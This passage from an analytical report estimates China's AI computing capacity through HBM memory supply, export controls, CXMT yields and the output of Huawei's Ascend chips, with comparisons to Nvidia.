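These numbers are close to what outsiders assume for CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate yields for its eight-layer HBM3 of 35 percent in the front end and 70 percent in the back end, or about 25 percent overall. They describe stacking as CXMT's main obstacle because thin dies warp, crack and bond badly, but by their figures the company loses far more dies in the front end.

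Taller stacks would lower the back-end yield. If all of that 30 percent loss came from adding layers, each layer would be added successfully 95.6 percent of the time, and a 12-layer stack would have a back-end yield of 59 percent. The leading suppliers are having trouble with cracks and heat in their own 12-layer HBM4.

### Why AI chips need so much bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. Processors have improved faster than memory, so an AI chip can spend much of its time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

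How much memory bandwidth matters depends on the workload. A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it has to reread the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and stored data about the conversation so far.

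Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes. A chip with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second can read them 40 times a second, so it can't write more than 40 tokens a second for one user. With 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit is 16. These are the bandwidths of the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950, the 950DT and the 950PR, which share the same logic die. (A real chip serves many users with each reading of the weights, so its total output is much higher, but the slower version remains at a disadvantage whenever memory sets the pace.)

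HBM gets its bandwidth mostly from width. An ordinary PC memory module has 64 data connections, whereas a stack of HBM4 has 2,048. Samsung runs each of them at 11.7 gigabits a second, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Dividing by eight to turn bits into bytes gives

2,048 × 11.7 / 8 ≈ 3,000 gigabytes a second

for one stack. So many connections only work over very short distances, which is why the stack has to sit right next to the processor.

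### Two South Korean companies and one American

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to the research firm Counterpoint. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. Samsung gained share with HBM4, which it began shipping in February.

Samsung may already lead in HBM sales. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based its estimate on regional export statistics, which are less reliable for this purpose than company accounts. UBS expects the two to be nearly level in 2027, with Samsung making 41 percent of HBM output, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39 percent.

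The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, based on second-quarter shares, is about 3,900 (50² + 33² + 18²), down from about 4,250 in the first quarter. As with the foundries, the drop makes little difference to China, because all three companies face the same restrictions. The South Korean companies' combined share of over 80 percent matters more. The United States has direct authority over Micron, the smallest of the three, but any control on HBM depends on what happens in South Korea.

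The three companies dominate HBM because they already dominated DRAM. By 2016 they were the only large DRAM makers left, with four decades of patents and investment. Making HBM also requires expertise in vias and stacking. The newest stacks need good logic manufacturing as well. Samsung, for example, makes the base die of its HBM4 on its own 4-nanometer process.

### What the December 2024 control covers

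On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, announced restrictions on sales of advanced HBM to China by all three suppliers. It required full compliance by December 31.

SemiAnalysis has given two different lower limits for the export control on HBM. HBM has gone through six generations: HBM, HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the control covers anything more advanced than HBM2E, while Wang and colleagues include HBM2E itself. Samsung's conduct fits Wang and colleagues' version. It shipped huge quantities to China just before the deadline, largely HBM2E according to Epoch AI, and it would have had little reason to hurry if HBM2E had remained legal to sell.

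### The stockpile

China bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the export control took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. They blame the US government and the press for signaling the restrictions months in advance.

Those four weeks substantially weakened the policy. The 7 million stacks are three and a half times the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in all of 2026.

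A stack in the stockpile holds 16 gigabytes, and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight of them. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, and that a fifth of Huawei's packages failed. By the end of 2025, Huawei would have used

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks

for 300,000 of the older 910B, which takes four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

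Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of that year. The stock has lasted longer, partly because other foreign memory kept arriving. But it is a one-time supply, and its slower stacks don't suit Huawei's newer chips.

### Diverted memory

Some foreign HBM still reaches China despite the control. Wang and colleagues believe Chinese companies continue to obtain HBM3, and Reuters' sources say it can cost several times the normal price (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

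Nobody has a good count of diverted memory. Epoch AI estimates that it will supply 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, and that in 2025 it saved Huawei enough of its stockpile for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative. It based them on unusual revenue at two distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If the buyers paid three times as much, the same revenue would represent a third of the memory. But the estimate would miss any memory supplied through other companies.

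The worldwide memory shortage probably limits this channel as much as enforcement does. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can sell everything they make to legal customers, so they have less reason to take risks with doubtful ones.

### CXMT and XMC

The stockpile is nearly gone, so China's supply depends increasingly on its own factories. CXMT began in 2016 as a project largely funded by the city of Hefei. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from Qimonda, Micron and South Korean companies. By the end of 2025 it had accumulated losses of nearly 37 billion yuan (about $5 billion), which few private investors would have tolerated for so long.

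CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9 percent of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Almost all of that revenue comes from ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues forecast that the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise steeply.

| End of year | Wafers a month for HBM | All CXMT wafers a month | Share for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
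| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

CXMT would then have 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers, up from 1 percent in 2025. Its share of working stacks would be smaller unless its yields caught up.

These are year-end capacities, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI adjusts for both, which cuts its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

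XMC, a smaller Chinese memory company, also makes HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent by 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for the supply.

CXMT has strong commercial reasons to make less HBM than the forecast assumes. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and those bits currently earn a higher margin. The company's gross margin reached 89.5 percent in the third quarter, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). The prospectus for its Shanghai stock listing did not mention HBM.

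Even SK Hynix has moved some HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM this year, according to the research firm TrendForce. Worldwide HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but revenue from DDR, the standard memory for computers, rose 500 percent, as 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports. Counterpoint expects most new memory factories to start production only in 2028.

Wang and colleagues therefore build government pressure into their forecast. Beijing wants AI chips, and state-backed funds own a large part of CXMT. The jump to 100,000 wafers depends on that pressure outweighing what CXMT could earn from ordinary memory.

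### CXMT's HBM3E

Until this summer, CXMT's difficulties with HBM3 suggested that it was not close to making more advanced stacks. Around the start of September 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that SK Hynix and Samsung brought into mass production in 2024.

Reuters reported on October 28 that two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production within two months, and one said that the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. The chip would probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

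Reports since then conflict on both volume and yield. On November 25, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. On December 5, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that CXMT had started volume production in November with a yield of about 40 percent. Two days earlier, the Japanese brokerage Nomura had estimated a yield of only about 25 percent after final testing, according to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026).

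The banks' yield figures may differ partly because they refer to different stages of production. If Morgan Stanley's 40 percent referred only to the dies, and 70 percent of the stacks then survived assembly, the overall yield would be 28 percent, close to Nomura's figure. Morgan Stanley's "volume production" and the "limited production" that Reuters' source expected could also be the same event. Neither bank's figure comes from CXMT, so the evidence supports only a range of 25 to 40 percent for the overall yield.

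Morgan Stanley also points out that the South Korean companies started with lower yields. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, cites a Chinese report that Samsung and SK Hynix had initial HBM3E yields of 10 to 20 percent, though neither company publishes such figures. The comparison somewhat favors CXMT, because a product that performs like HBM3 may be easier to make. But it shows that a poor yield in the first months is a weak predictor of the yield a year later. CXMT's reported target is 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027.

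Assembly may hold CXMT back. Its 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM was due in mid-2026 but has been delayed to the end of the year.

### Huawei's own brand of memory

Huawei announced two kinds of self-designed memory in September 2025. HiBL 1.0 is the cheaper one, meant for prefill and recommendation systems. HiZQ 2.0 is for training and decode, and gives the Ascend 950DT 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second (王, 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*).

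Huawei hasn't said who makes either memory. Branding the memory doesn't add manufacturing capacity, because a factory still has to make the DRAM. Epoch AI thinks the memory in the 950PR is close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, and that CXMT could be the supplier. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The source of HiZQ is less clear. If Downing is right that Huawei ships HBM while no Chinese maker produces it in volume, the stacks must come from small Chinese production runs or from abroad.

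The cheaper memory has already made one forecast look too low. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs. Patel and colleagues were right that such chips are poor at decode, but Huawei uses them for prefill.

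Huawei is also working on a more ambitious custom HBM, which it will present in a paper in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. It joins five layers by hybrid bonding, with whole wafers bonded before they are cut into chips.

That approach has a serious drawback for a manufacturer with low yields, because a factory that bonds whole wafers can't discard the bad dies first. If 35 percent of the dies on each wafer worked, and four of the five layers were memory, all four memory layers would work in only 1.5 percent of the stacks (0.35⁴). At a front-end yield of 85 percent, they would work in 52 percent. Designers can add spare circuits to rescue some faulty stacks, but the method still needs much higher die yields than CXMT appears to achieve for HBM now. It is also unclear whether the design is connected to the Ascend line.

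### From stacks to chips

The 950DT has four places for HBM. Epoch AI expects the units shipping in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes instead of the advertised 144, because CXMT is more likely to manage eight-layer stacks than 12-layer ones. Each chip then needs four stacks of 24 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026, which contain

240,000 × 4 = 960,000 good stacks.

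If a fifth of the packages fail, Huawei has to start with 1.2 million.

As a rough estimate, suppose a wafer holds 500 HBM dies. With Wang and colleagues' yields for HBM3, it would produce about 15 working stacks (500 × 0.35 × 0.70 / 8). Huawei would then need about 78,000 wafers, or a little over two and a half months of production at the rate CXMT should reach by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips looks high in light of the reports from October and November, since it requires more than a million Chinese stacks in a year when CXMT was still struggling with HBM3 and had barely started on HBM3E. Memory speed is another problem. For the chip to reach 4 terabytes a second, each of its four stacks has to deliver 1 terabyte a second, but standard HBM3 delivers only about 0.8. If CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, Huawei will have to accept a slower chip or use a nonstandard connection.

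Epoch AI's chip estimates also show how much of Huawei's HBM is Chinese.

| Source of the HBM | Huawei chips in 2026 | HBM per chip | Total HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, including stacks saved in 2025 | 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | 128 GB | 55 million GB |
| CXMT and XMC | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | 96 GB | 23 million GB |
| Diverted in 2026 | 80,000 Ascend 950DTs | 96 GB | 8 million GB |

Chinese factories supply about 27 percent of the total even on this generous estimate.

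### How long the shortage may last

The stockpile's share of that total will not be available in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E next year for about 800,000 accelerators, but expects more than 80 percent of the AI chips China ships to still lack it. At 96 gigabytes each, 800,000 chips would contain 77 million gigabytes. If Huawei gets 70 percent, as Epoch AI assumes for 2027, it would receive 54 million, well below the 86 million in this year's chips. At 144 gigabytes per chip, it would receive about 81 million. Unless diverted supply grows, Huawei will probably have no more HBM in 2027 than it had in 2026, despite CXMT's rapid expansion.

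In 2028, at 100,000 wafers a month and the same poor yields, CXMT would make about 1.5 million 24-gigabyte stacks a month. Less than six months of that output would match the total capacity of the stockpile of 13 million smaller stacks. A government that wants to keep China below some absolute amount of computing power can therefore count on the HBM control for perhaps two more years.

The control should help a government that wants to keep a lead for longer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and that it will still have 11 times as much in 2028. The three leading suppliers are also moving on to HBM4 and its successors while CXMT learns to make HBM3E. Forecasts are much rougher after 2028, but Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have ten times as much HBM capacity in 2030 as at the end of 2026.

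Controls on memory-making tools could push these dates back, but the current ones have large gaps. They cover Lam Research's tools for etching vias but not Tokyo Electron's, and they leave out the tools that glue wafers to carriers or cut wafers into dies.

Restrictions on stacking machines would probably achieve the least. Export controls already cover the advanced HBM3 bonding machines made by Hanmi, a South Korean company, but Patel and colleagues say older machines can do the job more slowly without adding much to the cost. China is also strong in some kinds of bonding. Samsung and SK Hynix recently licensed a wafer-bonding technology from YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, and Beijing is drafting an export control on it, according to 林.

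The tools that etch and fill vias look like a better target. CXMT already has hundreds of thousands of wafers a month of ordinary DRAM capacity, and it can make more HBM by converting existing lines, but it needs these tools to do so. Most of the tools it would need to go from 30,000 HBM wafers a month to 100,000 have yet to arrive or go into service. The few main foreign suppliers are all American or Japanese.

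Patel and colleagues believe that well-targeted controls could greatly slow the conversion, though they don't estimate by how many months. In 2024 CXMT bought years' worth of tools, expecting Washington to blacklist it, but Washington didn't. Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own via and stacking lines, so a control that named only CXMT would miss them. An agreement with Japan in early 2027 could still delay the later part of the expansion, but by 2028 most of the tools would be in place.

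The ban on EUV machines may hold back Chinese memory for longer than any of these measures. CXMT's next DRAM process is comparable to one that Micron developed without EUV, so CXMT can probably also manage without it, though with lower yields. But Samsung already builds its HBM4 from DRAM two generations beyond that.

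## How much computing power Huawei's Ascend chips add up to

Huawei's Ascend accelerators make up most of China's own output of AI computing power. They use SMIC's 7-nanometer dies, CXMT's memory and the last of the foreign stockpile. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 is based on 1.5 million of these chips.

### Three chips, three kinds of memory

Huawei is making three main accelerators this year, mostly because it has three kinds of memory for them. The table combines specifications from Epoch AI and *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

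| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 0.78 PFLOPS (16-bit) | 1 PFLOPS (8-bit) | 1 PFLOPS (8-bit) |
| Memory | 128 GB, foreign HBM | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 96 or 144 GB, HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Available from | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

Huawei still makes the 910C, its 2025 flagship, because the stockpiled HBM doesn't fit the 950DT. When the 950PR entered mass production early this year, CXMT could make ordinary low-power memory in volume but very little HBM. Huawei therefore gave the 950PR slower memory and sells it for prefill, and keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which is for decode and training.

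Xu describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of HBM, a label Epoch AI doubts. Either way, the design is more than a workaround for Huawei's HBM shortage. Nvidia, which does not face that shortage, sells a chip with the same rated 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth, the RTX Pro 6000.

Huawei's 950DT compares much worse with Nvidia's data-center chips in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. It has half the 8-bit speed of an H100 but similar memory bandwidth. Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. At assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. However, *The Straits Times' Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign (2026)* reports that Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. If the $20,000 price predates that increase,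 the 950DT now costs $32,000, and the B300 offers more arithmetic and more bandwidth per dollar.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI added up the chips that each source of memory could support, then divided each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1.979 PFLOPS. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI divided its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 0.989 PFLOPS.

Readers can reproduce the total from published specifications. Xu's keynote gives 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. That is 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, or 79% of an H100's computing power.

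| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

For Nvidia, the estimate is 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 each. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is then

880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 0.038

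or just under 4 percent. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has roughly a seventh of the speed. At the far ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches 6 percent.

The older 910C counts for more than the newer 950 in this table because it has much more logic silicon and does well in 16-bit arithmetic, while Huawei designed the smaller 950 around 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. If the 910C had to do 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed, it would be worth 0.39 of an H100, and the total would fall to about 710,000. The choice of measure affects the total about as much as the uncertainty over several of the inputs.

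The 950DT figure is the least certain because 240,000 of the 320,000 units depend on Chinese HBM, which Downing says was not yet in volume production in late November. But removing those 240,000 units lowers the total only to about 760,000, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's. The 950PR has a larger effect on the total, and its 750,000 units come from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. If Huawei shipped only half of them, the total would be about 690,000.

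Reported orders suggest that the 950DT figure could also be too low. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia. *LiveNews.co.nz's Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era (2026)*, a Huawei press release, describes a cluster of 256,000 cards already under construction. If these are separate projects and both use the 950DT, they need at least 416,000 chips, which is more than the estimate for the whole year, so some will probably be delivered in 2027.

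### Why other estimates differ

The figures for 2025 differ little. Epoch AI gives 800,000 Ascends, Patel and colleagues 805,000, and the research firm IDC 812,000, according to Tencent Technology's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026).

The forecasts for 2026 range much more widely.

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | Only 910Cs, no foreign memory |
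| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 800,000 | Huawei's plans at the time |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All sources of memory, including slower types |
| The Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million | Huawei's own expectation |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | Over 5 million | All advanced logic capacity goes to Ascends |

*IEEE ComSoc's Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026 (2025)* relays Bloomberg's figure as 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. A 910C contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies make about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is therefore almost twice Bloomberg's, though the two seem to agree if dies are mistaken for chips.

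Most of the remaining difference comes from the 950PR, which the low forecasts of 2025 did not include. It accounts for 750,000 of the 1.5 million units in Epoch AI's count.

The highest estimate, five million 910Cs, would be worth about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output this year. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that Ascends get wafers that phone processors and rival AI chips also need. Even so, it suggests that the HBM control has cut Huawei's output severalfold.

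### China's other chip designers

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power of Chinese-designed AI chips. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI cards in 2025, only about half of them from Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. If both sources are right, the average card from Huawei's Chinese competitors is about a quarter as fast as the average Ascend.

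Cambricon has the most ambitious plan. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that the company wants to ship half a million accelerators this year, including up to 300,000 of its two best models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that MetaX, a smaller designer, began mass production in May of a processor made entirely in China.

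These companies depend on many of the same wafers and memory as Huawei, so their growth partly limits Huawei's. If Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese designers' total output, that total is close to 5 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei's share were only half, the figure would be just under 8 percent.

### What Chinese-made HBM can support

The 2026 total includes chips made with the last of the stockpiled foreign HBM. To see what Huawei can sustain, Epoch AI also estimated output from Chinese-made HBM alone. It put this year's figure at 240,000 950DTs, equivalent to about 121,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces nearly 200 times as much computing power.

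The estimate splits that gap into two factors. One is how much usable HBM each company has, after counting the wafers and subtracting the losses in making and packaging the stacks. The other is how much arithmetic each company's chips provide per gigabyte of that memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

In 2028, after CXMT's expansion, the factors are 11 and 9:

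11 × 9 = 99

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's total computing power halves in two years, and its main cause shifts from how much memory Huawei has to how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. Huawei's memory disadvantage shrinks to less than a sixth of what it was, but its disadvantage per gigabyte more than triples, because Nvidia moves to much faster chips while SMIC's process barely improves. Extra memory therefore does less and less to help Huawei catch up. Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times its Chinese HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

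The 9 in that calculation is less certain than the 11 because it depends on Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia has not released. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes of memory per chip, while early reports gave about 1,000 and recent ones go as low as 192. If each chip had 1,000 gigabytes, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips. The factor of 9 would then fall to about 2.3, and the gap to about 25, close to the smallest gap Epoch AI considers plausible, a little more than 20.

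Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the gap is narrower:

2026: 73 × 0.96 ≈ 70

2028: 11 × 2.9 ≈ 32

The 0.96 means Ascends currently have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's chips. For years, chipmakers have improved arithmetic speed much faster than memory speed, so a company three or four years behind trails by less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. Bandwidth is the better measure for decode, while arithmetic speed matters more for training and prefill.

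By 2028, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. That figure leaves out the 950PR, whose memory may well come from CXMT. Adding this year's 950PRs to the 240,000 950DTs gives 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. A control on HBM can't limit 950PR production.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year, well above a published forecast of 1.4 million, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. China would then have 18 times its HBM capacity of late 2026. Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The calculation relies on guessed specifications for a chip that Huawei plans for 2029.

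Nvidia's output will grow by 2030, so its lead would be larger than those percentages imply. But 12 million to 18 million is half to three-quarters of what Nvidia ships this year. A government that wants a lead could accept that outcome, but it would be close to failure for one that wants to keep China's computing power below that of today's American industry.

### Linking many weak chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Engineers call a group of chips joined by a very fast network a scale-up domain, and Huawei sells its domains as SuperPoDs.

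| System | Chips in one domain | Data each chip can send per second | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB | Now |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB | Second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB | Now |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Up to 15,488 | 1.1 TB | Second half of 2027 |

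A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square meters. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system, which Nvidia then called NVL144 because it counted dies instead of chips. Nvidia's system has 72 chips, and Huawei's has 114 times as many. Huawei's own comparison therefore implies that one Rubin chip is as fast as about 17 Ascend 950s, close to the 17.5 that Epoch AI calculates.

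The numbers of chips per domain aren't directly comparable either. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips receive it. Huawei managed the same with 384 chips but can't with 8,192. The larger design joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups in a SuperPoD. Neighboring chips have a short, fast connection, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. A chip can send 1.0 terabyte a second into the network, but how much reaches a distant chip depends on the traffic.

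How much this hurts performance depends on the model. Many current language models are divided into "experts", parts that each handle only some of the text. A large domain lets an operator spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. The messages between the chips are tiny, which suits Huawei's network. The network would be poorly suited to a job in which every chip constantly exchanges large blocks of data with every other chip. Nvidia's chips also have a ninefold drop in bandwidth once data leaves the rack, but far more work fits inside the rack.

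Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well a full SuperPoD performs. The machine it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. In September it announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs. If each had the full 8,192 chips, they would contain over 8 million Ascends, several times as many as Huawei has ever made, so most of them must be far smaller. Huawei also claims that its new architecture can make a million processors work as one computer, but for now this is a design goal. The 256,000-card cluster was still being deployed and tested in late September, according to LiveNews.co.nz.

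Big systems also have drawbacks that rated speed doesn't show. They need more switches, optical parts and electricity, and some part is always broken. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks. Huawei is trying to reduce these problems by placing optics right beside the processor. According to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional optical modules in the Atlas 960, which saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time between failures. These are Huawei's figures for a product it has yet to ship.

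### Software and an earlier road map

Software affects how much of a chip's rated speed a customer gets. On identical Nvidia racks, one program for running language models produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and another produced 9,228. This nearly fivefold difference from software alone is not far below the sevenfold hardware gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's average chips.

Huawei's software layer, CANN, dates from 2018 and is years behind CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. The figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents therefore probably overstates what Huawei's customers can do with the chips, especially in training.

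CANN could improve quickly, though. Nvidia's software got good because demanding customers kept finding its faults, and Chinese labs short of Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei. The 950 supports CUDA's programming style, which should make it easier to move existing code. Huawei has also open-sourced much of CANN and promises outside developers 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power a year, about as much as five of its 384-chip systems provide.

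In September 2026 Huawei also brought its next chips forward, moving the Ascend 960DT from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year and setting the 960PR for the third. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. The 960DT should have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to *ServerNews' ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти (2026)*. Its planned 8-bit speed of 2 PFLOPS would match that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping more than four years earlier. The 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, so the lag would stay at about four years.

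An earlier launch doesn't produce any more memory. A 960DT has twice the speed of a 950DT but needs three times as much HBM as the 96-gigabyte version. With a fixed supply, switching to the new chip would reduce Huawei's total arithmetic by a third:

(2 / 288) / (1 / 96) ≈ 0.67

Customers would still gain, because they could do the same work while connecting half as many chips. But the new schedule is better evidence of how fast Huawei can design chips than of how many it can make. Huawei admitted at the same event that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

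### Stacking logic with LogicFolding

Over the next decade, Huawei plans to build its chips upward by stacking logic dies. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two dies and joins them by hybrid bonding, which fits twice as many transistors over the same area without shrinking them. Signals can also pass directly between the dies instead of crossing one die on long wires, which saves time and power.

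Stacking could help with memory too. A conventional AI chip exchanges data through its edges. If a die doubles in both length and width, its area and computing power quadruple but its edges only double, so computing power grows faster than the chip's capacity to move data. Memory bonded to the face of the die could use the whole area for connections.

Huawei is trying the method on phones first, with a 2026 Kirin chip that is only partly folded. Huawei reports that the chip has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter, uses 41 percent less power and runs at a 13 percent higher clock speed. It measured the power saving with the chip slowed down and the speed gain at full voltage, so a phone can't get both at once.

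An AI chip is much harder to fold, mainly because a stack works only if both of its dies do. If bad dies can't be removed before bonding, the 70 percent yield assumed for a phone die means about half the stacks work (0.7²). At the Ascend 950's 35 percent yield, only 12 percent would work, and with 800-square-millimeter dies, about 1 percent would. An accelerator also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat from the lower die has to escape through the upper one.

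The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process, though not its power efficiency. Nvidia should ship stacked logic in 2028, made on a much denser process. LogicFolding may keep Huawei from falling further behind in the 2030s, but it cannot increase Ascend output this decade.

### A small share can still be a lot of computing power

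Four percent of Nvidia's annual output is about two weeks of its production, but a country doesn't need to match Nvidia's total sales to train one very good model.

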